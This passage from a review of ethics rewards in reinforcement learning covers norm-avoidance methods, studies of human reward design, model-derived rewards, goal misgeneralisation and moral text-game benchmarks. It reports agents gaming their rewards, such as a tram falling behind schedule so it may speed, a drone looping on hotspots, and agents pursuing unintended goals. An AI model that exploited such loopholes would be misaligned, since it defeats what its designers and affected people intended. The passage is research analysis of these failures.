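To close the gap, Alcaraz gives the agent more Q-tables. One predicts whether an exception will cancel a norm. The agent counts as responsible for the exception if another available action would have made it less likely. If the agent then does what the norm forbids, this counts against it. Preventing such avoidance has lower priority than preventing real violations but higher priority than the task reward. A second version of the method also makes the agent prefer a fully compliant route to its goal when there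 is one, even if something else caused the exception. A third version excuses the agent if it caused the exception while properly pursuing another goal.

Alcaraz compared these versions on six small cases in which the result of every action is certain. In one of them, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it can wait at a stop to collect more passengers, fall behind schedule and then speed. An agent that simply maximised its reward behaved correctly in one of the six cases. The three versions behaved correctly in four, five and six cases respectively.

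These results show that the extra tables do what Alcaraz intended, but Alcaraz also decided which behaviour was correct. The second and third versions differ when a household uses less than its share of energy so that its neighbours can have some, and doing so then allows it to buy and store energy for itself. The third version permits the purchase because sharing is a goal in its own right. Alcaraz notes that anyone who disagrees can use the second version. None of the versions covers agents that work together, for example by creating exceptions for one another.

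The thesis also describes a more flexible agent, which treats actions as equally acceptable if their expected violations differ by no more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1, the taxi took a shortcut across the pavement. The designer must again choose how much wrongdoing to allow, but differences within the tolerance carry no penalty, so the agent would accept the violation for even the smallest gain. And because the agent applies the tolerance again at every step, a tolerance of 1 doesn't guarantee at most one violation per episode.

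A designer using this system has to write the norms, their exceptions and the facts that trigger them, but not an ethics weight. The second and third versions also require the designer to mark the agent's goals. Alcaraz developed an algorithm that learns exceptions from records of behaviour, though it must be given the norms beforehand. In the taxi experiment, the flaw was in a single handwritten line that treated every evening passenger as late.

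## Studies of how people write and tune rewards

Every handwritten ethics reward depends on lines like the one that went wrong in Alcaraz's taxi experiment. Few researchers have studied how people write these lines, how often they make mistakes in them, or where better numbers could come from.

### What the published record shows

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik searched seven databases for their systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. Their query returned 605 results containing the phrase "reinforcement learning" and at least one of eight others, such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment". They kept journal articles, conference papers and book chapters that appeared before 4 January 2024 and dealt with both subjects. They give the final number of papers as 62 in one passage and 48 in another, and each of their tables covers fewer than 48. The counts here come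 from those tables, where a paper can appear in more than one row.

| Question | Answer | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Which ethical theory? | Values of human experts | 13 |
| | Deontological | 12 |
| | Consequentialist | 11 |
| | Virtue ethics | 4 |
| | Unspecified | 5 |
| Whose ethics? | Designer, developer or researcher | 4 |
| | Human expert or demonstrator | 3 |
| | Human–machine team | 3 |
| | User | 2 |
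| | Cooperating human | 2 |
| Which environment? | Moving around with conflicting goals or values | 10 |
| | Sharing resources fairly | 7 |
| | Avoiding forbidden states or seeking preferred ones | 6 |
| | Sophisticated simulation | 2 |
| | Other | 10 |

The reviewers also recorded which part of the learning system each paper changed to make the agent ethical. Changing the reward was the usual method, used in 22 papers, while 8 papers changed the policy.

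The counts by theory are less reliable than they look, because most of the papers didn't name a theory and the reviewers had to assign one. They classed a paper as deontological if it contained explicit rules or norms, and as consequentialist if it didn't. Four papers by Rodriguez-Soto's team use the Public Civility Game, and the table lists two as consequentialist and two as deontological. Throwing garbage at a neighbour can be classed under either theory, depending on how the paper describes the penalty.

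Most papers also didn't say who had decided what was right. When a researcher wrote the reward and named no other source, the ethics presumably came from the researcher. The reviewers warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around their developers' moral sensitivities.

Different teams rarely used the same environment, so they mostly compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics. That comparison can't show whether another person, given the same task, would have written a better reward. Research outside machine ethics on how people design rewards can help answer that question.

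### Thirty experts and a simple gridworld

Designers commonly write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and change the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards this way. Seventeen were doctoral students, and the others were a postdoctoral researcher, master's students and advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

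They worked on a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. Its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 by 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 by 4 grid.

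The task has a simple correct reward, which gives 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward. Even so, 97% of the participants added rewards for something else, such as not being thirsty.

Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards within the hour. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards made the right policy the best one, but only 47% did with food and water in opposite corners. So 53% of participants wrote a reward that failed to express the task on at least one map, even though the reward consisted of only four numbers.

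One participant on the small grid gave 0.5 points for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. It could instead walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty (about 10 steps), and walk back. If the food is 3 steps away, the trip earns about 1.5 + 10 − 0.15 = 11.35 points in 16 steps, or 0.71 per step, so eating is worthwhile. If the food is 9 steps away, the trip earns about 4.5 + 10 − 0.45 = 14.05 points in 28 steps, or 0.50 per step. That is about the same as staying at the water, and on about 60% of such trips the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food, so the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

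The same participant had remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water. But according to Booth and colleagues, 83% of the participants judged each state by itself, giving the best state the highest number and the worst state the lowest. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, and the researchers consider this neglect the main cause of the faulty rewards. A designer who gives −1 for a broken vase and −10 for an injury because an injury is worse uses the same method. Even if the ranking is right, the designer can't tell from it what the agent will do to avoid or collect those numbers over a whole episode.

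### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

A reward can also express the task correctly but work with only one way of learning. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again. On a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated, agreement was 0.07 when they lowered the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they lowered the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05. A reward's rank with one setting was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank with another. Noise may explain part of the disagreement, since each result is an average over only 10 trained agents, but some differences were far too large to be noise. In a repeat with 1,000 agents per setting, one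 reward led to several times as many steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 as at 0.99.

The participants' rewards had a similar problem. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward each participant had tried. They called a submitted reward overfit if one of the participant's discarded rewards did clearly better with at least one of these algorithms. By this measure, 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfit. One participant discarded a reward that led to about 28 of 200 steps without hunger, and submitted one that led to about 0.2 with the same algorithm.

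The 68% is probably an overestimate of true overfitting. The threshold was 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or only 4 steps per episode. The test also ignored the algorithm the participant had used, so it can't be used to distinguish a reward fitted too closely to that algorithm from one that was a poor choice in the first place.

The finding matters for ethics rewards because researchers often judge the reward by how the trained agent behaves. If the agent stops hurting people after the designer changes a penalty from 5 to 8, the new number may be right for the task, or it may only suit that algorithm and that amount of training. Hungry Thirsty has an agreed measure of success that the participants didn't write, whereas the designer of an ethics reward usually has to write the measure as well as the reward.

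### What a crash is worth

Self-driving cars offer a large sample of rewards that put a number on harm. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 publications that train simulated cars by reinforcement learning, and examined the rewards of 10 in detail. They proposed eight checks that a designer can make without training an agent or, in the case of loopholes, after watching one. Each check looks for one kind of problem:

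- Unsafe shaping. The reward pays for a style of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, and nothing guarantees that the best policy remains the same.
- Wrong preferences. The reward ranks two drives in the opposite order from the one that people agree on.
- Wrong risk tolerance. The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would find unacceptable.
- Loopholes. Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward encourages.
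- Missing outcomes. The reward ignores something that matters, such as the comfort of passengers.
- Double counting. Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome, as when one penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills.
- Trial and error. The designer tuned the reward until the agent performed well.
- Incomplete description. The publication leaves out part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode.

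Knox and colleagues treat the last three as warning signs and the others as flaws. Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping rewards. All 10 rewards examined in detail left out at least one outcome that the researchers considered necessary, and only one of those 10 publications described its task completely. All eight research teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error.

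To check whether the rewards matched people's preferences, the researchers compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They assumed that everyone would rather leave the car parked. They could estimate undiscounted returns for nine of the 10 rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. The table shows seven of the nine rewards, with the collision penalties from the appendix by Knox and colleagues. The speed v is in metres per second.

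| Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 × damage (from 0 to 1) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| 100 (50 for hitting an object) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Of the other two, one subtracts 1 point when a drive ends badly, and the other has no collision penalty because it comes from a racing game. (For the last row of the table, the article prints a crash return of −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the rest of its calculation.)

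The penalty of 10 appears three times, and its severity differs each time. In the fourth row, arriving earns only 1 point, so losing 10 is serious. In the second row, the car earns 5 points every tenth of a second at the best speed, so it makes up for a collision in about a fifth of a second. The car that loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian earns points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so at 60 km/h it makes up for the penalty in about 0.17 seconds.

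Every reward in the table ranks a safe arrival above a crash, because a crash ends the drive and the chance to earn more, so the problems above don't mean that the cars would learn to crash on purpose. The rewards go wrong when the car can't be sure of arriving safely and has to decide whether the trip is worth the risk.

That is the purpose of the check on risk tolerance. If p is the probability of arriving safely, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

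return for parking = p × return for arriving + (1 − p) × return for crashing

For the fourth row, this gives −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p is about 0.83. Under that reward, driving is the better choice even if the car crashes on 16 trips out of 100. Each trip is about 20 metres across an intersection, so this amounts to one collision every 0.11 km. Under the reward in the last row, the most cautious of the nine, driving is still the better choice with one collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

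The same equation gives the penalty at which the car is indifferent. For the reward in the fourth row, that penalty is 0.9 plus 1.8 times the number of safe trips per crash. At the drunk teenager's rate of one crash every 2,040 km, or one in about 102,000 trips, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000. Few people would reach that number by comparing how bad a crash is with a reward of 1 for arriving.

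Designers have a reason to keep penalties low. An agent that has barely learned to steer crashes constantly, so a penalty of 180,000 would soon teach it to stay parked, and it would gain no more experience. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, or start from a policy that already drives fairly well. Either way, the designer has to write down the true penalty separately from whatever number helps the agent learn.

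They also suggest converting every outcome into money, as governments already do for risks to life. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so reducing one person's risk of death by one in a million is worth $11.60. A designer who uses this figure doesn't have to invent an exchange rate between time and deaths. But the figure is an average of what people will pay to avoid small risks, so using it also means making the moral assumption that saving enough minutes can offset a death.

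Money doesn't settle what to measure either. If the reward is based on progress along the route, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. The researchers write that they would much rather use the second taxi.

### Taking the numbers from a domain model

In *ME* (short for "modelled ethics"), Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) propose taking reward values from mathematical models. Ecologists deciding whether to cull an invasive species consult a model of the ecosystem instead of relying on intuition, and an agent that affects wildlife could train on the same kind of model. This would partly answer Wu and Lin's objection that nobody can list every harm, because a formula gives a value for every state without a list.

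The researchers compared model rewards with handwritten ones in three cases, each with five 20 by 20 gridworlds. In every case, a drone flies from a random start to a random goal. One programmer wrote five rewards per case, adjusting the numbers after each attempt. The researchers trained an agent with each handwritten reward in each of that case's gridworlds, for 75 runs, and did 15 more runs with the model rewards. All agents used Q-learning. With the model rewards, an agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and the formula's value for any other cell.

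#### Disaster aid

In the first case, the drone drops aid as it crosses a disaster area with five hotspots, cells with a higher gross domestic product (GDP) and a larger population. The model comes from a 2019 study by Song and Park, who fitted three equations to data about disasters. With g for GDP, a for area and p for population, they are (rounded):

deaths = 975.8 − 0.4389g + 0.0004a + 0.0702p

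people affected = 205,645 − 96.73g + 0.0954a + 18.02p

damage costs = 17,968 + 476.6g + 0.0425a + 0.2442p

Rigley and colleagues multiply the three results to get a cell's predicted damage. The reward for entering the cell is its predicted damage minus the highest predicted damage on the map, so it is never above 0. They subtract the highest value to keep the drone from circling the neediest cells.

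The handwritten rewards gave 10, 50 or 100 for a hotspot; 0, 50 or 100 for the goal; and −1 for any other cell. The best one gave 10 for a hotspot and 100 for the goal.

The researchers scored each route by the predicted damage of the cells it crossed, in total and per cell. The model reward beat the average of the five handwritten rewards on total damage in four of the five gridworlds, and on damage per cell in three. Results for the handwritten rewards varied a lot within a gridworld, and in some gridworlds the best handwritten reward beat the model reward.

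The subtraction probably explains how a handwritten reward could win on the model's own measure. Suppose the largest product on a map is 10 and the drone flies over cells with a product of 6. A route of 20 such cells relieves 120 units of damage and has a return of 20 × (6 − 10) = −80. A route of 30 cells relieves 180 units but has a return of −120. The longer route therefore has a higher score for total damage but a lower return.

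The handwritten rewards let the drone collect reward repeatedly in a loop, which the subtraction had prevented in the model reward. As written, the formula rewards the drone every time it enters a hotspot. With the best handwritten reward and the discount factor of 0.96 used in this case, stepping in and out of a hotspot forever is worth about 115 points, counted from the first entry, while the goal is worth at most 100. The best policy under that reward is therefore to keep re-entering the hotspot and never reach the goal, like the helper that kept coming back to help. If some of the agents did learn to do this, part of the variation between the handwritten rewards comes from a mistake with a known fix.

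#### Wildlife

In the second case, the drone crosses a game reserve and should disturb the animals as little as possible. The model is a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of prey x and predators y change over time:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − axy

dy/dt = βxy − Dy

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, K is the number of prey the land can support, a sets how many prey the predators kill, β sets how fast the predators multiply as a result, and D is the predators' death rate. Suppose there are 100 prey and 10 predators, with r = 0.5, K = 200 and a = 0.01. The prey then increase at a rate of 25 − 10 = 15. If the drone scares away half of the predators, the rate rises to 25 − 5 = 20. The model therefore includes the drone's effect on the prey as well as the loss of predators.

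Rigley and colleagues ran the model once with the animals undisturbed and once with the drone affecting them. They took the drone's effect from published data on how mammals react to drones. The reward was minus the size of the difference between the two runs. The handwritten rewards instead subtracted 10 or 50 points for entering a cell where animals would flee, gave 10, 50 or 100 for reaching the goal, and gave 0 or −1 elsewhere.

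The model's clearest success was that its agents caused no change in the animal populations or their dynamics in any of the five gridworlds. The agents with handwritten rewards changed both significantly more.

Arithmetic explains some of the failures. The programmer's first attempt subtracted 10 for disturbing animals and gave 100 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. When the agent is two steps from the goal with animals in between, flying straight on is worth −10 + 90 = 80. Going around them in four steps is worth 72.9, so the best policy disturbs the animals. The programmer later found that a penalty of 50 and a goal reward of 10 worked best. A detour then always loses less than the penalty, so the best policy avoids the animals wherever a harmless route exists, and the model's agents had shown that one existed in each gridworld. An algorithm that computes sufficient weights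 could have found such numbers without trial and error.

If agents trained with the better numbers still disturbed animals, the cause was not the size of the penalty but either that they hadn't finished learning or that the reward penalised the wrong cells. The second explanation is plausible, because Rigley and colleagues note that the cells where the model showed the most disturbance weren't the ones the handwritten reward marked. In that case, the model helped by giving better information about where the harm was, which adjusting a penalty could not have provided.

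#### Defibrillator delivery

In the third case, the drone carries a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped. The model is a formula for the patient's chance of survival when defibrillation comes after t minutes:

survival = 0.549 × t^(−0.584)

This gives a 55% chance of survival after one minute, 37% after two and 21% after five. The reward for entering a cell is the chance of survival given the flight time from there, minus the highest chance on the map. The programmer's handwritten rewards included penalties of 1 or 10 that built up with every 10 or 20 seconds of delay, and a penalty of 1 for every step.

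The plain −1 was the best of the five handwritten rewards, and its results equalled the model's. The model did better than the average of the five. Rigley and colleagues suggest that a simple reward is enough for a simple task.

Deleting the survival formula would also leave the best routes unchanged. Its values lie between −0.549 and 0, while the goal reward is 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, each extra step reduces the goal's value by a tenth, which already makes the shortest route best. In the disaster case, the same goal reward of 50 is negligible, because adding one unit of population with the other inputs at 0 changes the product of the three equations by about 620 million.

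### Whether the models really won

Rigley and colleagues conclude that setting values by hand is unreliable and that their approach is more consistent and better on average. The first conclusion is well supported, because agents with different handwritten rewards behaved very differently in most of the gridworlds, and the participants in Hungry Thirsty had similar trouble. The second conclusion, which relies on the comparison with the models, has weaker support.

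The average covers five attempts by a programmer who was still tuning the reward. A real designer would discard the first four if the fifth was better, so the fair comparison is with the reward that the programmer would have submitted. The model clearly beat the best handwritten reward only in the wildlife case. Participants in the study by Booth and colleagues tried an average of four rewards, and more than half of them still hadn't found one that worked on every map. The researchers chose five attempts because they cite four as the average number that experts needed for a small gridworld, but it is only the number that participants tried.

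One person also wrote all the handwritten rewards, as Rigley and colleagues acknowledge. The differences between the rewards reflect that programmer's choices, and another programmer might have noticed the loop in the disaster reward or started with a larger penalty for disturbing wildlife.

In the defibrillator case, agents trained with the model reward had a discount factor of 0.9, while those trained with handwritten rewards had 0.6. At the start, a goal reward of 50 that is 20 steps away is worth about 6.8 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 0.003 with 0.6. Since the ranking of rewards in Hungry Thirsty changed almost completely with the discount factor, this difference alone could explain why some handwritten rewards did badly.

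Using models didn't remove the handwritten ethics either. Song and Park's equations predict deaths, people affected and costs, but Rigley and colleagues decided to multiply the three, so doubling the property damage has the same effect as doubling the deaths. That is a moral judgement, and many relief workers would reject it. The researchers say that their method doesn't replace moral philosophy and that only the numbers that express a principle should come from models. In the disaster case, though, the choice to multiply is itself a principle, and it is harder to notice than a line that gives 10 points for a hotspot.

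A formula that predicts well can also be a poor objective. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a bad policy, mainly because the agent moves into situations that were rare in the data. The result concerns rewards learned from data, which Song and Park's fitted equations closely resemble. An agent that maximises predicted damage will tend to find the places where the equations overestimate it.

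The most serious problem is that the researchers scored the model largely with the formulas that supplied its rewards. They measured damage relieved with the three equations used for the disaster reward, and survival with the formula used for the defibrillator reward. The wildlife case is a partial exception, because one of its two measures, the change in animal populations, doesn't depend on the Lotka–Volterra equations. The model did best on that measure too, although the reward and the score used the same data on how animals react to drones.

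An independent test would need a measure that comes from neither reward. For defibrillators, this could be the survival of patients whose records weren't used to fit the formula. For wildlife, researchers could fly real drones along the chosen routes and count the animals that flee, or at least score the routes with reaction data from another reserve. Several programmers would each get the same amount of time and submit one final reward, and the agents would then fly on maps that nobody had used for tuning.

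Disaster aid is harder, because people have to decide what counts as the best use of a flight before anyone can measure it. The preference check that Knox and colleagues used for cars would suit this case. Relief planners could compare pairs of routes, without knowing which reward produced them, and choose the better route in each pair. If most planners preferred a route over a poor, crowded district to one over an expensive industrial estate, and the formula ranked them the other way round, it would have failed in the same way as a reward that ranks a crash above a parked car.

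Such checks take a lot of work in large worlds. Abouelazm, Michel and Zoellner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards except the eight checks. They point out that nobody can work out by hand every way a driving reward might encourage bad behaviour, and suggest starting from programs that automatically generate critical traffic scenarios. Those programs could supply the difficult cases, but people would still have to judge what the car should do in them.

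## Tests outside the training situation: new levels, text games and language models

Nearly all the agents described so far took their final test on the maps where they had trained. Craftax used new worlds for testing, but the same program generated them and the training worlds. A robot on a real street, or a language model that answers the public, will eventually face situations that were not in its training. A handwritten ethics reward can then fail in three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

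### Three ways to fail on a new map

The robot from the opening gridworld receives a penalty of 20 for entering a cell that contains a person. Without the penalty, the 4-step short route returns 16 and the 8-step detour returns 12.

The handwritten rule may not cover a harm that appears in a new level. Suppose nobody stands on the short route of a new map, but a dog is asleep there. The reward penalises only collisions with people, so the agent gets a return of 16 for running over the dog, and the policy with the highest return takes that route.

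The detector may miss the harm, for example if a wheelchair user is in the cell and the program that recognises people was trained on pictures of people standing up. If the program recognises the wheelchair user one time in ten, the short route still earns 16 − 0.1 × 20 = 14 on average, more than the detour.

The robot may also have learned a habit that matched the rule only during training. If the detour began with a left turn on every training map, turning left earned as much reward as avoiding people, so training could have produced either habit. On a mirror-image map, the person stands on the left-hand route. A robot that turns left runs into them and gets 16 − 20 = −4, while the detour on the right would earn 12.

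| What went wrong | Written return on the new map | Would training there help? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule doesn't cover dogs | 16 | no |
| The detector usually misses the person | 14 | no |
| The robot learned to turn left | −4 | yes |

In the cases of the dog and the wheelchair user, the robot scores well by doing harm, and more training would only make it do so more reliably. The robot that turns left scores badly, so training on mirror-image maps would correct it. This last case is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation although the training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) also uses the score to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a badly written reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls a gap between what the designer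 wants and what the reward encourages "outer misalignment", and a gap between the reward and what the agent pursues "inner misalignment".

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations. In CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, the agent starts at the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently.

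Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The agent that had only seen coins at the end also missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, suggests that a small advantage like this comes from having learned to stay alive and not get stuck, rather than from having learned a little about coins. It also reports that an agent that keeps learning on the new levels, without receiving any reward there, generalises correctly.

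The other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show how varied the accidental goals can be. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Its training reward doesn't determine which choice is right, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line. A robot that has only encountered people in yellow jackets could likewise learn to avoid yellow rather than people.

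In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. An agent can therefore come to pursue a means to its goal as a goal in itself.

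Inspecting an agent's estimates of future reward may not reveal such mistakes. Langosco and colleagues examined these estimates in CoinRun, where one part of the program estimates returns and another chooses actions. The estimates were high near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, moving past the place with the highest estimate. The estimates depended on the wall, but the agent had learned to move right, so its behaviour could not be inferred from its estimates, or the reverse.

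Shah and colleagues, at DeepMind, added examples in which the agent's own success creates the new situation. In one gridworld, the agent gets a reward of 1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, and a shield destroys the monster that hits it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around and learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples, although a shield had never earned it a reward. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

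In another gridworld, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. By the time it was good at chopping, it had usually cut down every tree, and it earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back. More training corrects a misgeneralised goal only if the agent can still learn from its environment after the damage.

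Even an immediate penalty doesn't always correct the behaviour. Shah and colleagues took an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner, and paired it with a partner that visited them in a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It could see its own negative rewards, but it was no longer training, so they didn't change its policy.

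The last example is InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave advice on shoplifting when asked. It may have learned just to be informative, because nearly all its training questions were innocent. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have approved of the answer. In that case the problem was the reward rather than how the model generalised. With a handwritten reward, the designer could check by computing the new behaviour's score.

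None of these rewards was meant to teach morality. Shah and colleagues also say that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples don't show how common it is. But there is some reason to expect the failure with ethics penalties, because a robot that has learned to turn left rarely meets the person again, so it gets little further evidence about what the penalty was for.

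Adding a few varied maps to the training set may not fix the problem. Suppose one map in a thousand is a mirror image. A robot that always turns left scores −4 there instead of 12, a loss of 16 points. Averaged over all maps, that is only 0.016 points per map, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never remove the mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the worst expected regret instead of maximising the average return. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a map and the agent's own, so the robot's regret on the mirror image is the full 16 points. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can still occur when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In the paper's gridworlds, agents trained on randomly chosen levels misgeneralised. Methods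 that pick levels by regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

The training program must still be able to generate the mirror image. The program computes regret from the written reward, so regret also can't reveal the dog or the undetected wheelchair user.

### Moral labels for text games

Text games contain a far wider range of harms than gridworlds, and researchers have labelled many of these harms. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) presents 25 text adventures in which an agent earns reward for solving puzzles and making progress. The researchers added moral labels to the source code of old games by the company Infocom, which runs to more than 400,000 lines. Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it concerns the agent or its surroundings, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3.

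Because the labels are in the game's code, the program detects a labelled event however the player causes it. But each label works only in its own game, so it can't guide an agent in another. To influence an agent's choices more generally, a designer needs a classifier that evaluates actions from their descriptions. The researchers call this classifier an artificial conscience.

Pan and colleagues built a larger collection, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it and reports newer results. MACHIAVELLI contains 134 interactive stories with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player picks from a list of actions. Its labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, stealing and killing, as well as the pursuit of power and harm to other characters' well-being. The violation total rises by 1 for every scene in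 which the player breaks a rule, so a lie counts as much as a murder.

Pan and colleagues trained one agent with an artificial conscience. If the classifier's score for harm exceeds a threshold, the agent's estimate for that action changes to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ

where λ serves as the ethics weight. The formula resembles an ethics reward, but it adjusts the estimate for the action at hand. A harmless-looking action that leads to harm three scenes later gets no deduction from it.

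Mujtaba and colleagues instead leave the trained agent alone and adjust its choices when it plays. They convert its estimates into a probability for each action and mix these with probabilities from their own classifiers:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

Suppose the agent would kill a guard with probability 0.9 and the classifier gives that action a probability of 0.05. With α = 0.5, the mixture lowers the probability of killing the guard to 0.475, so it makes violations less likely but does not rule them out.

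They tested the method on ten games. The table sets the harm done by an agent that picks at random to 100.

| Agent | Game points | Violations | Power | Harm to well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Adjusted in play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
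| Adjusted in play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |

Training on points alone produced 62% more violations than random play, because these stories often reward ruthlessness. The artificial conscience removed about nine tenths of those extra violations and lowered the score by only 7%. With α = 0.5, the newer method removed all of them but lowered the score by almost half. With α = 1, the classifier alone determined the agent's actions, and the agent scored no better than chance.

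Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method aligns agents better than the older one, although on these totals the artificial conscience seems to offer the better trade-off. The totals understate what the newer method can do against a specific harm, because they are averages over agents that each avoided only one kind. An agent steered away from killing with α = 1 killed half as often as the random agent, while the one with the artificial conscience killed about as often as the random agent. The newer method also lets a user choose a different harm to avoid without spending several hours per game retraining the agent.

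The experiment tests the classifiers on games they weren't trained on, but it tests each agent on the same game it trained on. Averaged over the kinds of harm, the classifiers had an accuracy of 88.8% and caught 89.6% of harmful actions. If a game offers a harmful action on 20 occasions and the classifier has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, it catches all of them in only about 12% of games.

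Mujtaba and colleagues also tried LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023 that hadn't been trained on the games. Instructing it to behave ethically reduced its violations from 104 to 97, but it scored barely more points than random play with or without the instruction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses stronger models in several roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays MACHIAVELLI games and detects violations, while a smaller model acts as five overseers that each score the available actions from 0 to 10 on one ethical dimension. The system still depends on the old labels, because its default action in each scene is the one with the fewest labelled violations.

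### A language model trained on one moral game

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) ran the most direct test of whether training with a handwritten moral reward carries over to new situations. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt contained the payoff table and both players' previous moves. The moves were labelled "action1" and "action2", and the prompt never mentioned a dilemma or cooperation.

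The moral rewards were the utilitarian and deontological ones from the team's earlier Q-learning experiments. The deontological reward was a penalty of 3 points for betraying a player who had just cooperated. Other models trained on their own game payoff, on the payoff and the deontological penalty together, or on the payoff first and a moral reward afterwards. All the models lost 6 points for an answer that wasn't one of the two moves. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, a strategy that repeats the other player's last move. The researchers trained five models with each reward.

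The rewards worked in training. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the deontological one almost never betrayed a cooperator. The model with the combined reward also learned not to betray cooperators. Defecting gains 1 point in any round of this game, so a penalty of 3 outweighs the gain.

The selfish model learned to defect, which isn't the best long-run strategy against tit-for-tat. Steady cooperation earns 3 points per round, while steady defection earns 4 points once and 1 per round after that. The training presumably rewarded each move separately, so the model learned to maximise the immediate payoff.

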